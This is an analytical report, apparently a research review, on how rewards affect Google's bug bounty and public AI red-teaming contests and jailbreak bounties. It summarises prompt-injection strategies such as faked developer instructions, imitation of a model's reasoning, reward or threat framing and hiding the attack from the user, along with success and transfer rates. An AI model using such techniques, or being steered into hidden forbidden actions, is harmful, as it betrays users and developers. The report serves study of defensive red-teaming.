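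Wang and colleagues therefore used a regression discontinuity design, which tests for a sudden jump at the date of a change. They fitted one line to the monthly bug counts just before July 2024 and another to the counts from July onwards. The gap between the two lines in July is the estimated jump. The method assumes that the count would otherwise have changed smoothly through July. The estimated jump was 10.1 bugs, but its interval runs from −8.0 to 28.2, so the data are compatible with no jump.

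Serious bugs can take months to find, so higher rewards might make the count climb faster rather than jump immediately. The researchers tested this by comparing the slopes of the two lines. Their best estimate was that monthly growth slowed by 11 bugs, but the interval ran from a slowdown of 30 to a speed-up of 8, which is too wide for a sponsor to draw a useful conclusion.

They also ran a Chow test, which checks whether two separate lines fit the whole period better than one. Two lines did fit better (p = 0.004). The pattern had probably changed by the second half of 2024, but the test can't identify the cause, and a trend that curved gradually could also produce this result.

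The new Cloud programme is the most obvious alternative explanation for the rise. About 40 per cent of the bugs before the split were in Cloud products, and when Wang and colleagues excluded Cloud bugs from the whole period, the total no longer rose. Google (2025) reports that the Cloud programme opened at an event for 40 of its top researchers and then brought in more than 200 distinct vulnerabilities. Publicity for the launch could account for some of these, but so could a delayed response to the July rewards.

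Wang and colleagues offer another reason why the total without Cloud stayed flat. In December 2024, Google offered a large grant to a small group of its best researchers, which drew them away from ordinary bug hunting outside Cloud. The grant came in the last of the six months, so it probably explains only part of the result. A sponsor shouldn't expect a similar increase in rewards to produce 37 per cent more bugs.

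The two comparison programmes had no statistically significant change in bugs of any type, and the gap between them and the main programme widened after July. The researchers found no similar widening when they repeated the analysis as if each comparison programme had received the increase instead. However, two programmes are a small comparison group, and at least one was changing. According to Google's review of 2024, payouts for abuse bugs rose by 40 per cent that year, although posted rewards were similar.

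### More high-value bugs, by some measures

The evidence is stronger for the bugs Google most wanted. Wang and colleagues used three labels for them. Tier 0 bugs affect products where an attack could have global impact, severity describes how serious the attack itself is, and high merit marks an exceptionally good report. A bug can have more than one label, so the rises in the table can't be added together.

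| Label | Rise in average bugs a month | Estimated jump in July | Supply elasticity (95 per cent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 0 | 3.00 | 2.34 | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |
| High or critical severity | 5.45 | 6.33 | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
| High merit | 3.17 | 3.95 | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |

All three averages rose by more than chance would readily explain. Only the Tier 0 bugs also had a statistically significant jump in July, with a p-value of 0.028. This jump is the closest the study comes to showing that the higher rewards caused an increase, but it is weaker evidence because the researchers ran the same test on the total and the two other labels. If nothing had changed and the four tests were independent, at least one would give a p-value this low about a tenth of the time.

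Supply elasticity measures how strongly the number of bugs responds to pay:

supply elasticity = percentage change in bugs per month ÷ percentage change in average reward paid

High-merit bugs rose 211 per cent, from 1.50 to 4.67 a month. The average reward for one rose 157 per cent, from $5,064 to $13,017. Dividing 211 by 157 gives an elasticity of 1.34. A value above 1 means the number of bugs grew by a larger percentage than the reward.

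Wang and colleagues emphasise that the estimates for Tier 0 and high-merit bugs are both above 1. Only the Tier 0 interval excludes values below 1, and that result comes from about 18 additional bugs over six months. The intervals are probably also too narrow, because the researchers repeatedly drew random samples from the bugs as if each were independent, even though one productive person can supply several. If a few such people had joined or left for reasons unrelated to the rewards, the estimates could have been quite different.

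The elasticity for severe bugs is much lower. The average reward for these bugs more than tripled, from $2,292 to $7,558, while the number found rose by 55 per cent, from 9.88 to 15.33 a month. The resulting elasticity of 0.24 is close to the range of 0.1 to 0.2 that Sridhar and Ng estimated for valid reports on HackerOne. The strong response to pay in Google's data therefore depends on how one defines a valuable bug.

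Changes in how bugs were labelled and reported may have inflated two of the measures. Google revised the product categories in its reward table when it raised the amounts, and in October it placed more than 150 Cloud products in the top two tiers of the new Cloud programme. Reviewers might then have given the Tier 0 label to bugs that they would earlier have placed lower. But Tier 0 bugs still increased when Wang and colleagues left Cloud out, so the Cloud changes can't be the whole explanation. The new bonus for exceptional reports also gave people a reason to write better ones, so some of the rise in the high-merit measure could reflect better documentation of bugs that people would have reported anyway.

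The higher rewards also seem to have changed where people looked. The share of bugs in ordinary products fell significantly, although the top reward for them had risen from $31,337 to $75,000. Wang and colleagues suggest that researchers switched from medium-value bugs to high-value ones. This suited Google, because medium-value bugs also take up reviewers' time. A similar shift could hurt a red-teaming sponsor who wants people to test many kinds of harm, since a large prize for one kind may draw attention away from the others.

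### Who found the additional bugs

Wang and colleagues divided researchers into veterans, who had submitted at least one report before the increase, and newcomers, who submitted their first report afterwards. Newcomers supplied a large part of the rise in the total, while veterans were the main source of the additional high-value bugs. Wang and colleagues think that some veterans had always been able to find such bugs, but that the old rewards hadn't paid enough for the work.

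The higher rewards may also have prompted veterans to write up bugs they already knew about. That could produce a quick jump in July, before anyone had time for months of new searching. The jump would happen only once, because fewer such bugs would be left by the time of a second increase. The study doesn't record when people discovered their bugs, so it can't distinguish old discoveries from new effort.

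The veteran group includes anyone who had submitted a report since 2018, so someone who reported a single bug in 2019 and came back for the higher rewards counts as a veteran, as does someone who had been active every month. The results therefore show that veterans produced more valuable work, but not whether the money brought back people who had left. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't fully study retention, and that comparing how long people stay before and after an increase would take a longer record.

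The monthly number of newcomers stayed about the same, as did the number who went on to find a bug. Most newcomers never found one. But a small group who joined after the increase were much more productive in their first six months than earlier newcomers. No single person accounts for the difference, and none of the group had moved from another Google programme.

The newcomers may have been more skilled than earlier ones, or willing to work harder because the pay was better. Some may also have come from bug bounties at other companies. Wang and colleagues can't distinguish between these explanations because Google's records don't cover people's work elsewhere. If many did come from rival programmes, Google gained effort that its rivals lost, so an industry-wide increase in rewards would produce a smaller gain.

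To explain why pay affected output but not the number of newcomers, the researchers distinguish professionals, who earn much of their income from bugs, from incidental researchers, who come across a bug while using a product. Incidental researchers need enough money to justify writing a report, but more than that makes little difference to them. Professionals can respond to pay by choosing harder targets or a different company. The pattern fits this explanation, but nobody asked the participants about their jobs or recorded their hours, so the explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

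An organiser who counted only new accounts would have concluded that the higher rewards attracted nobody, and would have missed the few productive people who arrived.

### After the first six months

The total number of bugs in the main programme kept growing until at least September 2025, but the later growth is much harder to connect to the July 2024 rewards. Bugs in the comparison programmes also increased in 2025, partly because Google added AI products to the abuse programme. More people also joined the main programme. They may have been responding late to the higher rewards, or AI tools may have made bug hunting easier for beginners.

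High-value bugs, those rated Tier 0 or high-merit, seemed to taper off in later 2025, even as the total grew. Wang and colleagues suggest that researchers had found many of them in late 2024 and that the remaining ones were harder to find. If so, higher pay sped up the search through a limited supply. But skilled researchers may also have moved to other companies, several of which raised their rewards in 2025, and monthly counts this small can fall by chance. The study supports a gain in high-value bugs that lasted at least six months, but doesn't establish that it lasted much longer.

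Google's overall payments continued to grow. According to heise online's *Google*, the company paid $11.8 million to 660 researchers across all its programmes in 2024 and $17.1 million to 747 in 2025. But nearly half of the $5.3 million increase came from invitation-only hacking events. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* lists four such events that together paid about $2.9 million, compared with $370,000 for two in 2024.

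A repeat of the experiment in 2026 might give different results because AI has changed the programmes. Google's *Expanding Transparency* says that the main programme now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, and that the average report is three times as long. According to Help Net Security's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026), Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws in its open-source programme on 1 October 2026 because most of a surge in automated reports were invalid. That programme was one of the two in the comparison group. A large reward increase today could attract many more invalid automated reports, which reviewers would have to read to find any additional serious bugs.

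### How far to trust a single increase

Wang and colleagues had data that outsiders couldn't have obtained, including reviewers' labels and the amounts Google actually paid, but outsiders can't check their analysis against the original records. All six researchers list an affiliation with Google, and one of them, Kotowicz, helped announce the increase. They do report results that are inconvenient for the company, such as the total not changing when Cloud bugs are excluded, which makes selective reporting less of a worry.

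The more serious limitation is that Google raised its rewards once, for everyone, on a single date, so any other event that summer could have affected the results. Wang and colleagues had no data on how many bugs Google's products contained from month to month, so extra reports caused by a release of faulty code could look like a response to higher rewards. They knew of no major reward changes at competing companies during the study, but couldn't check every programme or every broker who buys flaws for use in attacks.

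In 2024 Google also raised its top rewards for Chrome and mobile apps, and offered researchers a new way to receive payment. The higher rewards could have drawn people away from the main programme, while easier payment could have brought more in. Google's results for Android and its own devices and apps that year suggest that money does not overcome every difficulty. Submissions fell by 8 per cent, serious vulnerabilities rose by only 2 per cent, and researchers named Android's improved security as their main challenge.

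### What another increase would buy

Based on Google's experience, a sponsor of an old programme can reasonably expect much higher rewards for its hardest targets to bring more work on them, at least for a time. Each additional bug costs the sponsor more than the average reward, because it also pays more for bugs it would have received anyway. Google's monthly spending on severe bugs rose from about $22,600 to $115,900, and the programme received 5.45 more of them a month. Even if the higher rewards caused the entire gain, each additional severe bug cost about $17,100, more than twice the average reward.

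A second increase would probably cost more per additional bug than the first. If Google doubled the average reward for severe bugs again and the elasticity stayed at 0.24, it would receive about 3.7 more severe bugs a month. Its monthly spending would rise by roughly $171,000, or about $47,000 for each additional bug. That cost could be higher if the first increase had already used up a backlog of bugs, or lower if new products kept introducing flaws.

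Google had raised these rewards before. SecurityWeek reported that Google gave the difficulty of finding bugs as a reason in 2013, and later reported that the top reward had risen from $20,000 to $31,337. But the detailed labels that Wang and colleagues needed became available only in 2023, so they can't compare the responses to successive increases. In 2026 Google revised its Chrome programme in a way that may lower individual payouts, although it expected its total spending on rewards to rise, according to SecurityWeek.

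A further increase might also have less effect if competitors raise their rewards too. AI companies now compete for some of the same researchers, and OpenAI's top payout has since passed Google's 2024 maximum. One company can attract researchers from the others by paying more, but if all of them raise rewards together, finding more bugs would require people to work longer, switch from other jobs or learn the skills.

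## Turnout and yield in public AI red-teaming contests

Organisers of public AI red-teaming contests publish much less about their participants than Google's researchers did. They usually report totals and sometimes a ranking, but not which participants returned. The fullest figures come from Gray Swan. Its series began in September 2024 with the Ultimate Jailbreaking Championship, which Dziemian, one of its researchers, announced with $40,000 in bounties.

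### Two Gray Swan contests compared

Detailed results are available for two later contests: the Agent Red Teaming Challenge, held in March and April 2025, and the first Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, held late that year. The first seven rows of the table come from Gray Swan (2025), *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* and Dziemian and colleagues. The other rows are calculated from those figures.

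| | Agent contest, spring 2025 | Injection contest, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 30 days | Three weeks |
| Models attacked | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | About 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Attempts per participant | About 900 | 585 |
| Successes per participant | About 31 | 19 |
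| Success rate | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Prize money per participant | About $86 | $86 |
| Prize money per success | $2.77 | $4.63 |
| Prize money per attempt | 9.5 cents | 14.7 cents |

Turnout and prize money were both about 77 per cent lower in the injection contest than in the agent contest, so both offered about $86 per participant. This doesn't establish that each extra $86 attracts one more person. With only two contests, the match could be a coincidence, and Gray Swan increased the agent contest's prize pool only a few days before it closed, after most people had entered.

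The pay was also modest for the work involved. Nobody has published how long participants spent, but if each attempt took one minute, they earned on average about $6 an hour in the agent contest and $9 in the injection contest.

The gap in attempts per participant mostly reflects the different lengths of the contests. People averaged about 30 attempts a day in the agent contest and 28 in the injection contest. This comparison is uncertain because Dziemian and colleagues removed exact repeats before counting attempts, and no such step is reported for the agent contest. Their paper also gives the injection contest's total as "240K+" in one place, which would mean about 517 attempts per person instead of 585.

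The nearly equal success rates are harder to interpret because at least two differences in the rules affected them in opposite directions. The agent contest included both direct attacks, in which the participant talks to the agent, and indirect prompt injections. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that indirect attacks there succeeded 27.1 per cent of the time, compared with 5.7 per cent for direct attacks. A contest with only indirect attacks should therefore have had a higher success rate.

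The breakdown that gives those percentages puts the overall success rate at 12.7 per cent, not the 3.4 per cent in the table, so it uses a different base. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The base may be only the attacks that participants submitted for a ruling, since 12.8 per cent of those succeeded in the injection contest.

The injection contest also had a stricter test of success, because most attacks had to stay hidden from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the forbidden action in about 16 per cent of attempts, but its reply hid the attack in only about half of those cases, so the success rate was 8.5 per cent. For Claude Opus 4.5, the reply hid the attack in less than a quarter of the cases where the model took the forbidden action. Without the concealment rule, the measured success rates for these models would have been two to four times as high.

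The targets had changed as well. None of the models that Gray Swan has named from the agent contest appeared in the injection contest, and seven remain anonymous, so it is impossible to tell whether the attackers were better or worse the second time. The table gives three of the four terms needed to calculate the number of distinct flaws, but neither contest reported the fourth, the share of successes that were new.

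### A few people make most of the attacks

Averages per participant are misleading in these contests because a small group accounts for most of the activity. In the injection contest, the 50 most active people, about a ninth of the total, made roughly 88 per cent of the attempts. The top 50 by successful attacks accounted for about the same share of successes.

| | Top 50 | Other 414 |
|---|---|---|
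| Attempts each | About 4,800 | About 80 |
| Successes each | About 150 | About 2.5 |

If the same people led both lists, their success rate per attempt was no higher than anyone else's. They may have found more vulnerabilities mainly because they made far more attempts, over 200 a day. But they may have spent more time on the hardest models, which would hide an advantage in skill. Dziemian and colleagues describe the leading group as skilled.

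On these averages, a contest would lose as many successes if five of the top 50 left as it would if about 300 of the others did. Many participants also tried only part of the contest. Most of the 13 models had between 130 and 160 attackers, so the average participant attacked about four models.

The agent contest had a different sign of concentration. Its top five participants each finished with exactly 924 unique breaks, and Gray Swan ranked them by speed. This was probably the maximum score, since breaking 21 models in all 44 scenarios, or all 22 models in 42, would give that total.

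If so, each of the five broke almost every combination of model and scenario. The 22 models and 44 scenarios make 968 combinations, and everyone else together could have added at most 44 to those that any one of the five broke. The crowd mostly contributed more ways of breaking the same combinations, with an average of about 64 successes for each. Those extra attacks are useful to a developer who wants varied training data, but a sponsor who only wanted to know which combinations could be broken would have learned nearly everything from one excellent participant.

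A maximum score also causes problems in a series of contests, because participants who reach it have less reason to keep searching and the organiser can't see whether they improve between rounds. Gray Swan partly avoided this by offering other prizes, including some for being first to break a particular combination and for reporting harmless requests that a model had refused.

Those prizes spread the money fairly widely, though only 161 people, about 8 per cent of participants, won anything. The top ten in the final ranking received a total of about $53,700, or 31 per cent of the pool, and the other 151 winners averaged about $780. The participant in fourth place earned the most, $9,262. There was also a prize for first-time participants who achieved a break. The scheme was closer to the split prizes in the experiment by Hofstetter, Zhang and Herrmann than to winner-take-all, but Gray Swan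 hasn't reported whether winners were more likely to return.

The top ten also won fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. If an interview leads to a job, the public series may lose one of its best attackers. That person would then count as a dropout in a tally of returning entrants, despite still using their skills in the field.

Dziemian and colleagues found another kind of concentration when they looked for nearly identical attacks that worked in at least three scenarios, which fell into five groups. One person supplied all 63 attacks in the largest group, which covered 21 scenarios and nine models. Three other people each supplied one of the three groups with the next widest reach. Nine people contributed to the remaining group.

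This suggests that a contest could lose one of its most reusable methods if a single participant stayed away. But the researchers grouped attacks by similar wording, and people tend to reuse their own text. Another participant who had the same idea but worded it differently might have fallen outside the group. The finding shows how far one person's template could spread, but it doesn't show that nobody else would have thought of the idea.

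### Why successes kept rising

Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, reports that participants kept breaking the models at a roughly constant rate, "with no sign of a plateau". For each model, the paper's plot of successes against attempts is nearly a straight line. The lines should flatten if easy flaws were running out, so this looks like evidence that they were not.

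The lines show successful attacks, however, and the same attack can keep working until someone changes the model. A bug bounty that pays only for the first report of each bug measures how many different bugs participants find. Suppose that a model has 50 weaknesses, all equally likely to be found, and that participants make 30 successful attacks a day.

| Expected number | Day one | Day two | Day three | Day four |
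|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes so far | 30 | 60 | 90 | 120 |
| Distinct weaknesses found so far | 22.7 | 35.1 | 41.9 | 45.6 |
| New weaknesses found that day | 22.7 | 12.4 | 6.8 | 3.7 |

Successes rise in a straight line, while the number of new weaknesses found per day falls by 84 per cent. By the fifth day, participants would have found nearly all the weaknesses, but a chart of successes would not show this.

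In the contest, successes against Gemini 2.5 Pro and two other models began to rise faster somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that participants had found effective strategies and reused them. Successes against Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 rose sharply around the time participants discovered templates that worked widely.

New targets also helped to keep the lines straight. The organisers released four scenarios in a pilot wave, which they left out of the main results, and 37 more in two later waves. They added GPT-5.1 at the start of the last wave. Participants could switch freely to another model or scenario when a target became unrewarding. They also learned as they went, which could raise their success rate enough to offset a shortage of easy flaws.

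Chance probably contributed too. The organisers judged most attacks only once, and some successful attacks failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model. Someone who keeps submitting slight variations of an unreliable attack will therefore sometimes score without discovering anything new.

Counting the scenarios in which a model failed gives a better indication of depletion. In the two main waves, participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro about 1,670 times, and at least once in each of the 37 scenarios. Nearly 98 per cent of those successes therefore came in scenarios where someone had already broken it. Participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 about 60 times, in 13 of the 37 scenarios.

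The researchers also selected up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario. This gave them 2,679 attacks, an average of about seven per broken combination, which implies that the 8,648 successful attacks covered roughly 380 combinations. Gray Swan has the data to plot newly broken combinations against attempts, which would show whether the contest was running out of new combinations to break.

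Some successful attacks are also more informative than others. The 44 selected attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks from Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus. Developers may have learned more from the 60 or so successes against Opus, less than 1 per cent of the contest's total, than from the 1,670 against Gemini. If later rounds use more robust models, organisers could report far fewer successes and still give sponsors better information.

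An experiment with automated attackers illustrates the danger of relying on the total number of working attacks. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports that researchers ran two attack programs against the same small model. One produced 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies with three attacks that were in neither collection.

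The copy trained on the larger collection did worse. On 40 tasks where the original model was known to be weak, the most effective new attack hijacked this copy 19 times and the other copy 11 times. Chance could explain a gap of that size in a single test, but the copy trained on the larger collection also did worse in three of the four versions the researchers ran.

The researchers attribute the result at least partly to programs that had reworded a few tricks thousands of times. Both programs included checks for variety, but the checks measured differences in wording, and one program passed its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. Human participants probably vary their methods more, but the injection contest removed only exact copies, so its total would count the same superficial changes as separate successes. To address this, the researchers gave the attack program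 an extra reward for using a technique it hadn't found before, and a contest could pay people the same way.

### How much carries over to new models

The two Gray Swan contests took place several months apart, so comparing them gives a rough check on whether people found new methods when the models changed. In the agent contest, common successful strategies included text disguised as the developer's instructions and text imitating the model's own reasoning. In the injection contest, Dziemian and colleagues sorted attempts into 27 strategies, and imitating the model's reasoning had the highest success rate, at 4.3 per cent. Promises of reward and threats of punishment, which earlier research had described, had nearly as high a success rate.

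At this level of description, the injection contest produced little that was new. But labels this broad can hide discoveries, because a new version of an old idea may exploit a different weakness in a new model. An AI model also did most of the labelling. Most strategies succeeded between 3 and 4 per cent of the time, and none did far better than the rest.

Participants who returned with the same attacks would do less well. The researchers ran their 2,679 selected attacks against Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model that had not been in the contest. The attacks worked 16 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 2.5 Pro figure is slightly inflated because about an eighth of the attacks were selected for having broken that model. Even so, Gemini 3 Pro seems to block more than half of the attacks that would have worked before.

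That is a large loss for a returning participant, but 16 per cent is still well above the 3.2 per cent of contest attempts that succeeded. Attacks that have worked elsewhere are therefore a good starting point on a new model. Veterans keep part of their advantage, and some of a new round's successes will come from old attacks unless the organiser excludes them.

Gray Swan added OpenAI's o3 near the end of the agent contest, when participants had already practised for a month. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* warns that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks on o3, which was 2.5 per cent, almost the same as for the older o1. Either the practice gave attackers little advantage or o3 was robust enough to offset it.

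### The 2026 rounds

Gray Swan planned to repeat the injection contest every quarter, but it held five more rounds between the start of 2026 and August. The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists these rounds and describes the scenarios as attempts to cause irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or sending money, during realistic tasks. It doesn't give the number of participants, how many had competed before or how many new weaknesses they found.

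Turnout and yield figures don't appear to be public for any of the 2026 rounds, and the research paper on the series covers only the first contest. The schedule shows that Gray Swan still considers the contests worth running. It is weaker evidence about participants, since a company could keep holding monthly rounds with a shrinking group as long as sponsors valued the findings.

In October 2026 Gray Swan opened its largest contest so far, Indirect Prompt Injection Black. According to Kahn, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the $300,000 prize pool, and Gray Swan planned to release new scenarios every week until 2 November. At $86 per participant, that pool would cover about 3,500 people. If only 464 entered, as in the first injection contest, the average would be about $650.

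No turnout figure for this contest seems to be public yet either. A figure well below 3,500 would show that the earlier ratio was a coincidence or no longer holds, but not necessarily that people had lost interest. The new contest tests models inside the software that companies use to run them as agents. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, attributes the shrinking pool of attackers to the extra skill this takes. The leading participant in the company's early contests was a lawyer from Melbourne.

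Kahn also reports that membership of Gray Swan's Discord channel, about 15,000, hasn't fallen. The agent contest drew almost 2,000 people, equal to about 13 per cent of that number, and the injection contest drew 464, equal to about 3 per cent. Channel membership is a poor guide to retention because people can stop competing without leaving the channel.

Fredrikson attributes the stable number to a lot of work to keep the community engaged, and told Kahn that without it the community "definitely would be shrinking". The redesigned platform also offers certificates that participants can use to show their skills. These and the practice challenges between contests could bring in newcomers, but a beginner would need time before they could replace someone who made 4,800 attempts in three weeks.

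Public rankings may undercount the skilled people who keep working with Gray Swan. The platform also runs private contests for AI developers, with vetted participants who sign nondisclosure agreements, and top performers in the public contests can earn invitations to other testing work. Someone who moved to private work would look like a dropout in the public rankings.

### What other contests add

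In LLMail-Inject, which Microsoft began in December 2024, participants wrote emails intended to hijack an AI email assistant protected by several defences. It advertised $10,000 in prizes and drew 839 participants, far more than the first injection contest attracted with four times the money. That is about $12 in prizes per participant, so the figure of $86 per participant clearly does not apply to contests in general.

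Microsoft's public dataset for LLMail-Inject contains 370,724 submissions from the first of the contest's two phases and 90,916 from the second, a fall of 75 per cent. People may have left, those who stayed may have tried less often, or the second phase may have given them less time or a less attractive task.

Repetition can inflate a count of attempts. Only about 208,000 of the dataset's 461,640 submissions were unique. If the same proportion held in Gray Swan's agent contest, its 900 attempts per participant would include only about 400 unique ones.

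Participants in LLMail-Inject had motives other than money. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the adaptive prompt injection challenge LLMail-Inject* (2025) quotes the third-prize winner, Tsun-Han Chiang, who said he learned a lot from studying the defences and analysing his results, and connected the contest with his job training language models. Microsoft says that one of its aims was to educate people about prompt injection attacks. However, it had an obvious reason to publish favourable comments, and a prize-winner isn't a typical participant.

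People who enter to learn may also have less reason to return. Someone who wants to understand prompt injection may learn enough in a few weeks, and another round on a similar assistant would teach them less. Organisers who rely on this motive would need to change the defences or the type of target, as well as the wording of the tasks.

A contest run by HackerOne and Hack The Box, a company that provides hacking exercises, had 504 registrations but only 217 active participants (43 per cent). If one round of a contest reported registrations and the next reported active participants, turnout would seem to fall by more than half even if the same people took part in both. The difference between these two measures may also explain why Gray Swan's summary of its agent contest refers to "thousands of red-teamers", while the research paper counts almost 2,000 who made attempts.

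The best-known early events took place at DEF CON, an annual hacker conference in Las Vegas. At the August 2023 event, 2,244 people each spent 50 minutes at a laptop attacking models from eight developers. They held 17,469 conversations, or about eight per person. At the 2024 event, 495 participants examined a single open model, OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI, and could earn money by showing that its documentation needed to change.

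Turnout fell by 78 per cent between 2023 and 2024, but the two events had very different requirements. A conference visitor could join the 2023 event on impulse and leave within an hour. The 2024 event required a documented argument about a model's flaws, which probably put off most casual visitors whether or not they had enjoyed the first event. The organisers held a third edition in 2025 despite the lower turnout.

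In these contests, format seems to affect turnout at least as much as prize money. Turnout was highest when people could start immediately with little preparation, as at DEF CON in 2023, or when the contest was long and had many kinds of prize, as in the agent contest. The events differ in too many other ways to establish the cause. Still, a sponsor who makes a contest more technical can expect fewer participants, and a drop would not prove that earlier participants were dissatisfied.

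### Whether anyone has followed the same people

None of the published results from these contests track individuals across rounds, so readers cannot calculate retention or tell whether returning participants find more new flaws than newcomers do.

Public rankings offer a partial substitute. Gray Swan lists its leading participants by username, so a researcher could check how many names in one contest's top 50 reappear in the next contest's. That would cover many of the people who make most of the attacks, but not the roughly 400 other participants in a contest the size of the first injection round. It would also wrongly count people as having left if they changed their username or returned but performed badly.

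Gray Swan could presumably calculate retention from its account records and publish it without identifying anyone. If it also published the share of newly broken combinations that came from returning participants, readers could tell whether those participants were still effective.

Government sponsors have a reason to ask for these figures. NIST describes such competitions as a way to assess how secure AI systems are under adversarial pressure, and that pressure depends on who is attacking. The UK and US institutes already receive the full data from the injection contest, though Dziemian and colleagues don't say whether the data identifies accounts.

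A single pair of rounds would give only a rough estimate of the return rate among top participants, who matter most. If 35 per cent of the top 50 returned, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 22 to 48 per cent. The same rate among 464 participants would give an interval of about 31 to 39 per cent, which is precise enough for planning. Gray Swan had held six rounds by August 2026, so it could combine five successive pairs and narrow the range for top participants considerably, although the same people would appear in several pairs.

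## Jailbreak bounties and funded contests run by AI developers

Anthropic and OpenAI also pay outsiders directly to attack their models, and each has made several offers in a row. These offers usually require a universal jailbreak that gets a model to give dangerous scientific information, mainly about biology. This is much harder than most of the attacks that earn prizes from Gray Swan. A Gray Swan contest produces thousands of successes, but a jailbreak bounty may produce one or none, so its results are much weaker evidence of whether participants are still effective.

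### Anthropic's classifier bounties

Anthropic's bounty offers test Constitutional Classifiers, a safeguard that blocks information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For the first one, Anthropic invited independent jailbreakers to attack a prototype that protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A jailbreak counted as universal only if it got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions in detail. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking the prototype over two months, and none of them found a universal jailbreak.

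Anthropic then opened a demonstration to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight questions arranged as levels. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that one team passed every level with a universal jailbreak. Two more bounties followed. "Not stated" in the table marks figures that Anthropic's announcements don't give.

| | First bounty, 2024 | Public challenge, February 2025 | Bounty on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 | Standing bounty, March 2026 terms |
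|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could enter | Invited jailbreakers | The public | Participants through HackerOne | Accepted applicants |
| Participants | 183 | 339 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Effort | Over 3,000 hours | Over 300,000 chat interactions | Not stated | Not stated |
| Top reward | $15,000 | $20,000 | $25,000 | $35,000 |
| Total paid | Not stated | $55,000 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One | Not stated | Not stated |

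Anthropic's public challenge offered $20,000 to the first participant to pass all eight levels with one jailbreak, and $10,000 to the first to pass them with different jailbreaks. Anthropic paid four teams a total of $55,000, which was $25,000 more than those two prizes combined. Participants averaged about 885 chat interactions in just over a week. That is close to the 900 attempts per person in Gray Swan's month-long agent contest, although one jailbreak attempt can take several messages.

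For the next bounty, Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered participants access to an updated version of the classifiers before release. The company has since moved to a standing programme. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) says it accepts applications continuously and gives participants free access to a model with the latest safeguards. That makes it easier for them to return when the safeguards change.

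The top reward has more than doubled since the first bounty, but the safeguards have changed too, and a stronger safeguard takes more work to break. The increase therefore doesn't show that participants became harder to attract. The figures also don't show how many of the 183 people in the first bounty tried again in February 2025, or how many took part in the later bounties.

### OpenAI's biology bounties

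OpenAI held three biology bounties between July 2025 and July 2026, then replaced them with a continuous programme. *Bio bug bounty* (2025) and *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* (2025) set nearly the same task, with ten questions and the same prizes. *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the number of questions to five. For all three, OpenAI invited people from a list of trusted biology red-teamers and considered applications from others. All participants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

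| | First bounty, 2025 | GPT-5, 2025 | GPT-5.5, 2026 | Continuous programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | From 29 July | From 16 September | 28 April to 27 July | From July 2026 |
| Questions to answer | Ten | Ten | Five | Not stated |
| Reward for a universal jailbreak | $25,000, first only | $25,000, first only | $25,000, first only, later $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Prize for using several jailbreaks | $10,000 | $10,000 | None listed | None listed |
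| Participants and hours | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| Total paid | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| Universal jailbreaks | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published |

According to heise online's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety*, the source for the GPT-5.5 testing dates, participants could attack the model only in Codex Desktop, OpenAI's coding application.

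On 9 July 2026, with more than two weeks of GPT-5.5 testing left, OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward to $50,000 and announced that the bounty would continue on GPT-5.6 and later models. It described the change as part of strengthening its biology safeguards. OpenAI may have raised the reward because nobody had claimed the original $25,000, or because someone had and it expected the next jailbreak to be harder to find. Outsiders can't tell which, so they can't use the reward in the way Ozment proposed, as a sign of how secure the model is.

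People who had applied for the GPT-5.5 bounty did not need to apply again. This makes returning easier and suggests that OpenAI wants to keep the group it has assembled. It also means there are no longer separate rounds to compare, so measuring retention would require counting how many people who tested one model also tested the next.

Even the three separate bounties are hard to compare, because they did not all have the same number of questions. A jailbreak with a 70 per cent chance of working on each question, independently of the others, would work on all ten about 3 per cent of the time and on all five about 17 per cent of the time. The actual gap is probably smaller, because real questions differ in difficulty and a jailbreak that works on one is more likely to work on another. Still, if someone won the GPT-5.5 bounty after nobody had won the earlier ones, the smaller number of questions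 alone could explain it.

### One prize for a very hard target

Participants in Anthropic's first bounty spent an average of about 16 hours each. Someone with a one in 200 chance of winning a $25,000 bounty would earn an average of $125 for 16 hours of work, or about $8 an hour. A $50,000 reward would double that to about $16. But about 199 of every 200 such people would earn nothing with either reward, and Hofstetter, Zhang and Herrmann found that people were less likely to return after a winner-take-all contest than after one with 20 prizes.

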